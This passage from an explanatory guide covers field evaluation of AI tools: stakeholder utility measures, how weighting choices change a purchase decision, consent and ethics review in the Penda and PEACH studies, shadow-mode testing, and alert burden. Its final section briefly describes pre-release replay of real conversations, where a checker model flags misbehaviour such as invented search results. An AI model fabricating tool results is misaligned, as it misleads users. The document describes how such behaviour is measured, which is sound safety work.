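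A hypothetical example shows how these interests conflict. Suppose that out of 100,000 posts, 1,000 break the rules, and the software flags 3,000, including 900 of the bad ones. If the platform removes everything flagged, its moderators don't have to read any of those posts, but 2,100 harmless posts disappear. It could instead remove only the 500 posts that the software rates most likely to break the rules, 490 of which do, and send the other 2,500 to moderators. If the moderators judge all of them correctly, only 10 harmless posts disappear, but they have to read 2,500 posts, including 410 that break the rules.

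The software flags the same posts under both arrangements, and 100 bad posts stay up either way. Automatic removal is cheaper for the platform and easier on the moderators, while human review is much better for people who post harmless messages. Measuring the model's accuracy would not help anyone choose between the two arrangements.

The counts also depend on who decides which posts are harmless. Jabbour and colleagues want evaluators from different backgrounds, including people whom the offensive posts target. A protocol should therefore specify who labels the posts and how to handle disagreements, because a majority vote could override the people a slur is aimed at.

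### Capability after use minus capability before

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes a more formal method, called Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation or SCU-GenEval. It defines the utility of an AI system as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

*U*(*u*, *G*, *D*, *t*) = *C*(after) − *C*(before)

Here *C* is capability, *u* is the user or other stakeholder, *G* the goal, *D* the setting and *t* the time of measurement. Capability is a list of indicators, such as decision quality, safety and how much a person remembers, so utility is a list of changes in those indicators. The evaluator calculates utility separately for each combination of person, goal, setting and time so that a gain for experts doesn't hide a loss for beginners.

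"Before" can mean either what a person could do before ever using the tool or what they can do without it at the time of the test. Suppose a junior programmer could fix 10 of 20 test bugs before she had a coding assistant. Six months later, she fixes 14 with it and 8 without it. The gain is 4 compared with her starting point and 6 compared with what she can now do alone. The second gain is larger only because her own skill has declined, so she fixes 2 fewer bugs alone than she did at the start. An evaluator who hasn't chosen the comparison in advance can report whichever gain looks better.

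The four stages of SCU-GenEval determine what goes into the formula. The paper illustrates them with DevAssist, an imaginary coding assistant that a company is considering for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that DevAssist scores 89% on a test of whether its code works and that engineers complete tickets 32% faster with it. Based on those figures alone, the company would adopt DevAssist.

In the first stage, the company lists the stakeholders and their goals. The stakeholders are senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, engineering managers and the end users of its software. In the second stage, the company chooses constructs and indicators for those goals. The constructs are engineering speed, skill acquisition, security, teamwork and end users' trust, none of which the vendor's coding test measures directly.

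The third stage is to predict how the tool will change people's abilities. For example, junior engineers may learn less if they no longer struggle with hard problems. Engineers may also develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. In the fourth stage, the company tests these predictions by comparing people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. It follows them over time and reports the results for each group.

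The order of the stages makes sense, because a company that starts with the available data tends to find goals that fit that data. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* attributes the failure of the healthcare cost algorithm in its case list to the lack of the first stage.

The formula works less well for people who are affected by a tool but don't use it. Patients don't use AI Consult, for example, and recovering from an infection is not a capability in the usual sense. It is simpler to measure what happens to these people. In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the single primary outcome was whether a patient experienced treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. This is an outcome measure, because it records what happened to the people the work was for. A process measure would record how well clinicians did the work, for instance whether they chose the right treatment.

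### How the weights decide the verdict

In the DevAssist example, utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. To decide whether to buy the tool, the company could multiply each group's utility by a weight and add up the results. The weights below are illustrative and not from the paper. The first set might reflect each group's share of the staff, and the second might suit a company that worries more about security.

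| Group | Utility | First weights | Contribution | Second weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | +0.4 | 60% | +0.240 | 30% | +0.120 |
| Junior engineers | −0.3 | 35% | −0.105 | 30% | −0.090 |
| Security reviewers | −0.5 | 5% | −0.025 | 40% | −0.200 |
| Total | | | **+0.11** | | **−0.17** |

The same measurements make the tool look worth buying with the first set of weights and harmful with the second. For these three scores, the total is always positive if senior engineers get more than about 56% of the weight and always negative if they get less than about 43%. Between those values, the sign depends on how the company divides the rest of the weight between junior engineers and security reviewers. A calculation like this shows how much people can disagree about the weights and still agree about the purchase.

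Weighting by headcount assumes that a problem matters in proportion to the number of employees who deal with it, but a small security team may protect millions of customers. The example also gives no scores for managers or end users, so both sets of weights implicitly give them zero. Adding the scores makes sense only if 0.1 means the same amount of benefit or harm for every group, which would be hard to establish for things as different as a junior engineer's learning and a security reviewer's effectiveness.

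*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* allows weights for combining one stakeholder's indicators into a single score, but only as a step in reporting, and it warns that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". A company can often avoid combining scores across groups. It could set a limit for each group, such as no measurable decline in the security of released code, and reject or change the tool if it breaches any of them. It could also make different decisions for different groups. Giving DevAssist only to senior engineers might protect the juniors, but security reviewers would still have to check the code the seniors wrote with it.

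Setting limits also involves value judgements. A company that refuses any loss for anyone may never adopt a useful tool, and accepting large losses for a small group is much like giving that group a low weight. But limits are easier to discuss with the people concerned. A security reviewer can probably say how many extra vulnerabilities would be too many, while few people could say whether their interests deserve a weight of 5% or 40%.

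### What evaluations of AI scribes leave out

Evaluations of ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, tend to focus on efficiency and satisfaction. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in routine use. According to its table, five systematically measured both efficiency and satisfaction. None used a validated questionnaire or similar instrument to assess communication between patient and clinician, though three reported people's impressions of it. Two reported impressions of how well the notes preserved the patient's story. None studied effects on clinical reasoning or compared results by patients' language or demographic group.

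The review is a single-author viewpoint based on a small, hand-picked sample, so it can't establish how common these gaps are. Hospitals may also have measured things that they didn't publish. According to the text, all six studies measured time savings or satisfaction, but one of them is marked in the table as measuring neither. Ekstrom's standard for measuring efficiency is time recorded by the software, yet two of the five studies marked as measuring efficiency used only surveys and interviews. The evidence on efficiency, the best-covered subject, may therefore be weaker than the table suggests.

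The choice of unit can also make a benefit look larger. Ekstrom cites a report that Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in ten weeks by giving scribes to more than 7,000 physicians. That is less than 14 minutes per physician per week. The saving may still be worthwhile, but a hospital could judge that more easily if it had set a minimum saving per clinician in advance.

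A patient survey can miss what matters to patients if it leaves out things they might worry about. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, most patients who had experienced a scribe found it helpful and wanted their clinician to use it again, but the survey did not specifically ask about communication, privacy, trust or accuracy. Most respondents were 70 or older, and the response rate is unknown.

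Clinicians' opinions also have limits. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* found that most of the participating physicians and psychologists felt less burdened by documentation, but it did not establish whether they saved time or whether the notes were accurate. But participants did report omissions and insufficient coverage of the psychological and social side of patients' conditions. This is a good reason to interview users before choosing measures, since timing their work would not have revealed these problems.

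Some of the missing measures would be easy to add. Ekstrom suggests adding a standard question about communication to the patient surveys that many hospitals already run, then comparing answers from before and after they introduce the scribe. Checking whether the tool works equally well for different patients takes more effort. In Singapore, where Ekstrom works, a consultation may switch between languages while several relatives speak, and the software has to identify who said what. If clinicians spend longer correcting those notes, the average time saved won't show it. Ekstrom recommends that hospitals with diverse patients deliberately include more consultations in other languages, aiming for at least 30% of the sample.

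Evaluators' training may also influence what they measure. *About this playbook*, the introduction to a guide for evaluating generative AI in low- and middle-income countries, warns that technical teams often overlook a product's effects on people, while specialists in measuring those effects may neglect the technology. The guide therefore has separate levels of evaluation for the model, the product, its users and its wider impact. A team with only one kind of specialist will probably leave out some of these levels.

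### Who gets to choose

The people who build or sell AI systems tend to decide whom to consult. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners about their projects and interviewed ten of them. When asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics.

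Practitioners often did not involve people they expected their system to affect. About a third (32%) said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

The interviews suggest some reasons. Nearly all interviewees said their own or a customer's managers had set the system's objective, and none described choosing it with users or other affected people. Eight of the ten saw possible conflicts between their employer's commercial interests and what stakeholders might say. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

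This is indirect evidence about evaluation, because Kallina and colleagues studied how companies develop AI systems. They also used a convenience sample, mostly from an online research panel, and their interviewees were volunteers interested in the subject. Still, a company that doesn't ask affected people what a system should do seems unlikely to ask them how to judge it.

Consultation may also come too late. The most common ways of involving outsiders were trying out prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which usually happen after the company has settled the main features. Similarly, an evaluation might ask patients whether the questionnaire is clear after managers have decided to measure only time savings. To have real influence, the people affected need to help choose the measures and define failure.

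Evaluators should also hear from people who aren't keen to take part. Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their answers extra weight in the analysis, so that enthusiasts don't dominate the results. This matters when a tool spreads through a workplace, because people who avoided it in the pilot may later have to use it.

Not everyone affected should have a veto. A platform can't let people who send abuse set its moderation policy, and a hospital with a limited budget can't meet every request. But whoever makes the final decision should record which groups they consulted, what those groups asked for and why some requests didn't become measures. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a request was considered and refused or overlooked.

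### Fixing the choices in advance

Two competent teams could follow all these steps and still choose different stakeholders, measures and weights, so critics say this kind of evaluation is too subjective to reproduce. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* replies that researchers have long-established methods for checking whether a measure captures a concept, and that benchmark designers also make subjective choices, usually without stating them. It proposes registering the choices before deployment, so that others can inspect them and check whether the team kept to them.

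Registration also guards against choosing a measure because its result looks good. Suppose a tool has no effect on any of ten independent measures, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing a false effect. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that picks its main measure after seeing the data can then report a chance result as a success. Agweyu and colleagues limited this risk by naming one primary outcome and registering their trial. Ekstrom likewise advises hospitals to register their evaluation plans before introducing AI scribes.

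*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes a protocol that covers the setting, the constructs and outcomes, the expected mechanisms, the comparisons, the timetable and the groups to report separately. It omits weights and decision thresholds, which should be included. Otherwise, the DevAssist company could follow the protocol perfectly and still choose its weights at the end to get the answer it wanted. For the visit summaries, a hospital might write that it will buy the tool only if it saves at least 40 seconds per visit after corrections and patients understand their instructions at least as well as before. It should also decide in advance what to do if only one of those conditions holds.

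Registration makes a choice visible and harder to change, but doesn't make it fair. A company could openly register a near-zero weight for its security reviewers' priorities. The reviewers could at least object before the rollout, if they can see the plan and someone has to answer them.

Plans also change for good reasons, such as too few people signing up or a technical fault leaving gaps in the data. Schwartz and colleagues recommend documenting such departures so that readers can take them into account and the team can decide whether to repeat part of the study. The team should also report effects it didn't anticipate and label them as unplanned findings, which need more confirmation than the registered ones. If an unplanned finding is a serious harm, though, the team should pause the tool before confirming the finding.

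## Getting permission to test on real people and real records

A test can affect people even if nobody acts on the model's output. During Penda's rollout of AI Consult, the software also sent the notes of patients in the comparison group to the model, although their clinicians never saw an alert. Such a silent test uses patients' records and leaves a log of how staff did their work. Before the first live case, the evaluator has to settle whether the work counts as research, who reviews it, who has to consent and who may read the logs. These decisions also affect the results, because people who refuse, or whom the evaluator isn't allowed to ask, don't appear in the data.

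### Research or quality improvement

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on people or their identifiable records usually needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US. Quality improvement aims to make one organisation's service better, and managers can often approve it themselves.

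A field evaluation can easily be both quality improvement and research, since a clinic deciding whether to keep its tool may learn something useful to other clinics. Korom and colleagues describe their study of Penda's rollout as quality improvement, but they also treated it as research. They obtained approval from the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a Nairobi-based health organisation, and a licence from Kenya's national research commission. The health ministry, the digital health agency and Nairobi County also approved the study.

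In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that answers hospital staff's questions about preparing patients for surgery. Singapore General Hospital's Research Quality Office classified the study as quality assessment and decided that it didn't need ethics approval. The risk to patients was low, because staff had to finalise each decision before they could consult the chatbot. But a low-risk study can still be research, and an American review board might well have classified this one that way, because Ke and colleagues calculated a sample size, tested the chatbot's accuracy against a hypothesis and presented the results as evidence for the wider field.

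Planning to publish doesn't by itself make a test research, since people publish accounts of quality improvement too. It is safer to have someone outside the project decide which it is, in writing and before the test starts, because the project team has an interest in the quicker route.

### Whose consent, and who was left out

In the later randomised trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues asked both patients and clinicians for written consent.

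| | Penda rollout | Penda trial | PEACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Committee approved the study | Committee approved the study | Hospital office judged approval unnecessary |
| Patients | Clinics' general consent form | Written consent before the consultation | No consent step described in the methods |
| Staff | Written consent for a survey | Written consent to take part | Briefing before they took part |
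| Who remained | 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits | 10,591 of 10,913 eligible patients, before later exclusions | 80 questions from a team of ten |

Penda's general consent form covers follow-up calls and the use of de-identified data for research. The ethics committee accepted it because the study used routine data and patients received the same care they would have received in the rollout without the study. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended. Using the general form made a very large study practical, but a patient who signs it may not realise that a language model will check the clinician's notes.

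Consent also seems to have affected only whether a visit was included in the analysis. Penda turned the alerts on for particular clinicians, so a patient who hadn't consented could presumably still see a clinician using them. A consent form should state whether refusing keeps the AI out of a patient's care or only keeps their data out of the study.

About 22% of eligible visits were missing from the rollout study because the patient had not consented. The comparison between the two groups of clinicians can still be fair, but the result is less certain for Penda's patients as a whole. If the tool reduced errors by 4 percentage points among patients who consented and had no effect among the others, the overall reduction would be about 3.1 points.

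In the trial, only 322 eligible patients (3%) declined. The researchers had already excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that patients prefer a specific request. The researchers also excluded people who lacked the mental capacity to consent and people who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Delaying emergency care to explain a study would be hard to justify, but because of this exclusion we can learn little from the trial about how the tool works in emergencies.

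Missing consent from clinicians reduced the sample more than patients' refusals did. The researchers dropped 570 patients who had agreed to take part because the clinician who saw them had not consented. An evaluator who plans only for patients' refusals could therefore end up with far fewer cases than expected, particularly where staff cover each other's shifts.

Even local approvals changed who was in the data. The rollout study left out Penda's one clinic outside Nairobi County, with 3,878 visits, because the researchers had sought approval only in Nairobi. For the trial, they also got approval from neighbouring Kiambu County and could include all 16 clinics.

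The PEACH study lost no participants because of consent forms, but this did not make its data more representative. The nurses all had more than two years' experience in the clinic, and the doctors had at least six months in anaesthesia. They asked only 80 questions, in a clinic that sees about 120 patients a day. New staff might have asked different questions or left out more of the patient's history, and the study can't show how the chatbot would have handled that.

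### Silent testing under US health rules

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out a tool that looks for fractures in X-rays. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A tool that reads notes and explains its alerts might meet the conditions.

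If the software is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration's rules on investigational devices can apply to a test even when the output is hidden. The rules exempt a diagnostic device if the test is non-invasive, puts no energy into the body and doesn't guide a diagnosis without confirmation by an established method. A silent test on existing records can often meet these conditions because clinicians never see the output. Without an exemption, the review board assesses the risk, and a study that poses a significant risk also needs the agency's approval.

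An exemption from the device rules doesn't remove the need for ethics review or consent. But since 2024, the agency's rules have allowed review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk studies that meet certain safeguards. This matters for silent tests, where asking thousands of patients for consent could cost more than running the model.

Privacy law also distinguishes research from quality improvement. Under the federal health privacy rules, a hospital may use identifiable records to improve its own quality without asking each patient, as long as its main purpose isn't to produce generalisable knowledge. For research, it generally needs the patient's authorisation, a waiver or data without identifiers. A team should go back to its reviewers before it shows clinicians any output, because it can then no longer argue that the test cannot influence care.

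### Europe's rules on testing and monitoring

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses. *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and worker management among the uses open to real-world testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to allow such testing for high-risk systems covered by several product safety laws, including the one on medical devices.

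*Article 60* of the EU AI Act covers tests that providers run before a system goes on sale or into service. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. To try an unreleased version on real applications, the supplier of the rail operator's hiring software would have to submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get both the plan and the test approved. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the supplier can treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The supplier must also register the test and finish it within six months, which it can extend by another six. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

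According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, which reproduces the Act's text, participants must give informed consent before a test, after receiving clear information about its nature, its objectives and any inconvenience to them. The recruiters are clearly participants, but it is less obvious whether a job applicant is. The Act defines a subject of testing only as a person who participates in it, and an applicant may not even know that software is ranking her. Still, she has the most to lose, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, which gives the reasons for the rules, refers to the possible consequences for individuals, so the sensible reading is that she should be asked too. For her consent to be free, she would need to be able to apply without the software and without hurting her chances.

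Article 60 doesn't cover an office's trial of a product already on the market or of a tool with no high-risk use. Data protection and employment law still apply to these trials.

The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapters that contain Articles 60 and 72. As of December 2026, both articles therefore appear to be in force, while the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not. The practical effect is unclear, so a supplier planning a test now should ask the national authority.

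The EU AI Act's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, in proportion to the risk, and to collect and analyse data on how they perform. Providers need a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027, according to the Commission's *Article 72* page. Providers of products that already have a monitoring system under other safety laws have some choice in how to avoid duplicating it.

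This monitoring duty won't cover every high-risk system in use. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to systems on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore use hiring software bought in early 2027 for years without its supplier having to monitor it under Article 72. Where the duty applies, much of the data will come from customers' workplaces, so an employer should agree with the supplier on which logs to share.

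### Who may read the logs

To check a tool's advice, someone has to see what the model received, what it answered and what the person did next. Penda's clinical leaders could see all of this for more than 8,000 model calls a day. AI Consult left out patients' identifiers, but the text of clinical notes can still contain names or other identifying details. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing identifiers as soon as data enter the system. Its method for free text combines a search for fixed patterns, such as phone numbers, with a language model that recognises names in context.

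That reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Ke and colleagues warn that algorithms can re-identify people even in anonymised data, and they ran PEACH on a secure government platform that staff could reach only from hospital laptops. Longo and colleagues recommend limiting access by role and keeping a tamper-evident record of everyone who opens the data. Evaluators should also consider who will read the data later. Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit de-identified data from 2,000 expert-reviewed cases in a public repository, and a consent form that mentioned only the clinic's own staff would not cover that use.

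### When the log becomes a staff record

The logs used to evaluate a tool also show which staff ignored it. As part of its coaching, Penda gave clinicians their individual scores for unresolved red alerts and their ranks among colleagues. Another employer could use the same numbers to decide on pay or dismissal, but they would be a poor basis for that because a clinician who rightly rejects bad alerts can get the same score as one who never reads them. Staff who fear the score may also follow advice they doubt, which would inflate the evaluation's estimate of how useful they find the tool.

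Signed consent gives employees little protection, because they may not feel free to refuse their employer. For this reason, European data protection authorities doubt that employers can usually rely on consent to process staff data. It helps more to agree with staff or their representatives on what the logs are for, and to rule out other uses in writing. In Germany, works councils already have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

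Managers usually need only group results, but in a small team, averages can reveal an individual's results. Suppose six clinicians with equal numbers of visits leave 30% of red alerts unresolved on average, and a second report gives 28% for five of them. The sixth clinician's rate must be 6 × 30 − 5 × 28 = 40%. The evaluator should therefore set a minimum group size and avoid publishing averages for overlapping groups that allow such subtraction.

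Someone outside the line of management can hold the key that links codes to names. The plan should make an exception for immediate danger to patients, and say in advance what counts as danger and who gets told. Coaching is harder to arrange, because a coach needs to know whom to help. An employer could give individual results only to the clinician and a peer coach, and bar use of the results in appraisals.

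Anonymity goes further, and Penda used it for its clinician survey. It probably makes criticism easier, but the evaluator can't compare a person's answers with how they used the tool, or find those answers if the person wants to withdraw them.

The same problem limits how soon an evaluator can delete the key. If people can withdraw until 15 days after a study, as Penda's patients could, the evaluator must be able to find their records until then. After that deadline and any remaining checks, the evaluator can destroy the key and keep the coded data for as long as others may need to verify the results. Named logs kept "just in case" are the most likely to be used in someone's appraisal years later.

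## Running the model silently beside the work

In shadow mode, also called a silent trial, a model runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people doing the work. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for it. This lets evaluators see how the model performs on real cases before its mistakes can affect a decision.

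A model that did well on old records may do badly on new ones. *The silent trial* (2022) describes software that looks for blocked kidneys on ultrasound scans. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. That score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live cases, no better than chance, and recovered only after the team made corrections.

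Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, give several reasons why this can happen. The mix of patients may change, or live data may arrive in a different form from the research data. A model may also depend on information in the finished record that wasn't there when it had to answer. If someone tested AI Consult on completed notes, for example, it could use a blood result that arrived after the clinician had chosen a diagnosis.

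### Setting up a silent run

1. Write down the result that would permit the next stage, and the result that would stop the project.
2. Freeze the version, including the model, its instructions, its settings and any documents it consults. If someone changes one of these, start the count again.
3. Feed the model live cases at the moment when people would use it, with only the information available then.
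4. Log each input and output, the delay, and every case where no answer came back.
5. Hide the output from everyone who could act on it. Decide beforehand whether someone outside the team will watch for urgent dangers, and whom that person should tell.
6. Compare the output with what people decided and, later, with what happened.

Missing answers matter because accuracy figures often cover only the cases a model answered. If 95% of a model's answers are correct but 10% of cases get no answer in time, the model gives a correct, timely answer in only 85.5% of cases.

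Campanella and colleagues built STEP, a system that automates the routine parts of this work for pathology, where specialists examine tissue on slides. It regularly searches for new cases, sends each slide to the model and stores the result. It labels each job with the slide and the model version, so overlapping searches don't process a slide twice, and it can record failed jobs instead of leaving gaps. The team installed it at three institutions to run EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The installations don't show whether EAGLE helps anyone, but they suggest that hospitals with different computer systems can share a meaningful part of the engineering. Campanella and colleagues haven't yet measured how much work that saves.

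A silent run should also put the same load on the system as real use. After Penda launched AI Consult, its staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts arrived too late. Responses had slowed as the number of simultaneous requests grew, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed. Korom and colleagues report that engineers then rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. A silent run across all the clinics at once, with response times logged, could have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the tool.

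### Hiding the output or delaying it

Ke and colleagues used a looser design for PEACH, the Singapore hospital's chatbot for preparing patients for surgery. PEACH runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and draws on 35 of the hospital's protocols. Staff consulted it only after making each decision, with a senior doctor's help if needed, and recorded whether its advice matched the senior doctor's.

This design suits a chatbot, which can't answer until someone types a question. It also gives evaluators the staff's reactions immediately. But it is not completely silent, because a nurse who reads a worrying answer can reopen her decision, and what she learns may change how she treats the next patient.

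PEACH answered 78 of 80 questions correctly. The researchers submitted the same questions twice more, and it got 75 of them right all three times. It got one wrong every time, advising patients to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol had a three-day rule for the whole family of drugs, but the only example it named was a different drug. After the team added empagliflozin to the protocol, the chatbot answered correctly. A public benchmark would probably have missed this fault, because it came from the wording of a local document.

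The evidence that PEACH is more than 95% accurate is weaker than it looks. Ke and colleagues found a significant difference from 95% using the corrected total of 235 right answers out of 240. But those answers came from only 80 questions, and the team had already fixed the protocol behind the repeated error. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 95% would at least match PEACH's score on the first 80 answers about 23% of the time. Testing the corrected version on new questions would have been better.

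Penda's stricter design hid the alerts completely from clinicians without access to AI Consult and logged them for comparison. Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the alerts than for those who didn't. Without the hidden alerts, Penda might have credited the tool with fixing problems that clinicians would have fixed anyway as they completed their notes. The measure still depends on the model's ratings, so a lower rate shows more agreement with the model, but not necessarily better care.

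Unlike PEACH and AI Consult, EAGLE and the kidney software don't use generative models, so they are useful as examples of method but provide little evidence of how a language model would perform.

Campanella and colleagues report that a review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review also found that methods and measures varied widely and that no formal guidelines exist. Some trials concentrated on technical scores that weren't clinically useful, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A claim that a product has "passed a silent trial" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it had to do to pass. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues classify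 silent studies separately from the monitoring of tools in live use, which is sensible because a silent study has no effect on care to measure.

### How many false alarms staff can bear

Suppose a silent run covers 1,000 cases a day. The model raises an alert on 10% of them, and reviewers judge 60% of the alerts correct. That makes 100 alerts a day, 40 of them false alarms.

Whether 40 false alarms a day is too many depends on who receives the alerts. If 25 clinicians each see 40 patients a day, each clinician gets an average of four alerts, one or two of them false. If a false alarm takes one minute to dismiss and a correct alert takes three minutes to deal with, the alerts take 220 minutes a day in total, or about nine minutes per clinician, which seems bearable. If the same alerts all go to two pharmacists, each spends nearly two hours a day on them and will probably start dismissing some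 unread. The evaluator should also check the busiest hour in the log, since many alerts may arrive at once.

A correct alert adds nothing if the clinician would have fixed the problem anyway. If clinicians fixed 30 of the 60 real problems later in the visit without seeing an alert, only 30 of the 100 interruptions would have been useful.

One day is too short to settle this. With 100 alerts, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten percentage points, so the usual number of false alarms could be from 30 to 50 a day. After ten such days, the margin is about three points. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the 900 cases without an alert. If they find problems in 5 of 100, the model is probably missing about 45 a day and catching only 60 out of 105.

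A team can often adjust how readily the software raises an alert. In Greater Manchester, seven hospital trusts used shadow mode to choose a setting for non-generative software that examines chest X-rays. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, explain that the software detects up to 124 findings, and hospitals have to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the queue. The researchers ran it on 13,802 new X-rays to see how many each setting would flag, and on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with lung cancer to see how many cancers it would catch.

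| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Share of new X-rays flagged | Share of cancers flagged | Flagged X-rays to read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% | 12 |
| 32 | 21.6% | 95.9% | 23 |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% | 39 |

The clinicians settled on 32 findings. The number of extra X-rays given priority for each additional cancer helps explain why. If 1% of the new X-rays show cancer, as the researchers assumed, going from 18 findings to 32 gives priority to about 210 more X-rays for each additional cancer. Going from 32 to 41 gives priority to almost 1,200 more for each, although that estimate rests on a difference of only 18 patients. And if nearly four X-rays in ten have priority, priority no longer saves much time.

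For the imaginary tool with 100 alerts a day, an evaluator might require that at least half the alerts are correct, that clinicians would get no more than two false alarms on an average day, and that 95% of answers arrive within three seconds. If the tool passed, it could move to a small trial with visible alerts, but not to a full launch. Even if the averages are good, a single piece of advice that could have seriously harmed a patient should halt progress until someone has found the cause.

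### What stays unknown while the output is hidden

A silent run can estimate how many alerts people would receive but not what they would do about them. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that it can't directly establish whether software reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. At Penda, reviewers found the red alerts from the first month generally sound, yet clinicians often didn't act on them, in some cases because they were used to writing up a visit after the patient had gone to collect medicines. A silent run that assessed only the quality of the alerts would have led people to expect too much of the tool.

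The number of alerts can change once people see them. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as clinicians learning to avoid the errors.

Some faults occur only when the output is visible. In early testing of AI Consult, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the section the clinician was still writing. This could produce another red alert, and then another. In shadow mode there is no pop-up to acknowledge, so the loop would never have started.

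The human decision is also an imperfect standard for judging the model. PEACH's first answers agreed with the senior doctor's in 53 of 58 cases. But when two more senior doctors answered the same questions, agreement between pairs of doctors ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the five mismatches may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion, and PEACH and the doctor may have made the same mistake in some of the 53 matches. To deal with this, Ke and colleagues graded answers first against the hospital's protocols, then against international guidelines and evidence, and then through discussion among experts.

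In Manchester, the older X-rays came only from patients whose original report had described an abnormality. The study therefore can't show whether the software would catch a cancer that the radiologist had missed, which is probably when it would be most valuable.

Later events can settle some disagreements between the model and the human, but the human's decision also affects those events. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that the model advised against and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether she would have recovered without it. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate the results of deciding differently. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, 15 of the 20 recovered, and the model would have given it to all 100. The estimated recovery rate under the model's advice is then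 75%. This estimate holds only if the 20 patients were like the other 80, and there would be no data for it if doctors had never given the drug.

### When the recorded case stops being a guide

A recorded case is even less useful for testing a chatbot or an agent that works in several steps. Suppose a customer told a bank's chatbot that her new card hadn't arrived, and the chatbot asked for her address. The record contains her reply, but a new chatbot might ask whether she wants to cancel the card, and the record has no answer to that. If a new system has a 10% chance of departing from the record at each step, the record still fits in about 35% of cases after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty.

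Hiding an agent's output from staff doesn't make the agent harmless. An agent that can edit files or order a replacement card has to work on a copy of the system or with those actions blocked.

### Replaying conversations to an unreleased model

One solution is to stop after the new model's first reply, before the conversation can diverge. OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and OpenAI piloted them before releasing GPT-5.4. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later tested the approach on about 1.3 million conversations.

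In one method, researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a search. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in use, and they can check the forecast after release.

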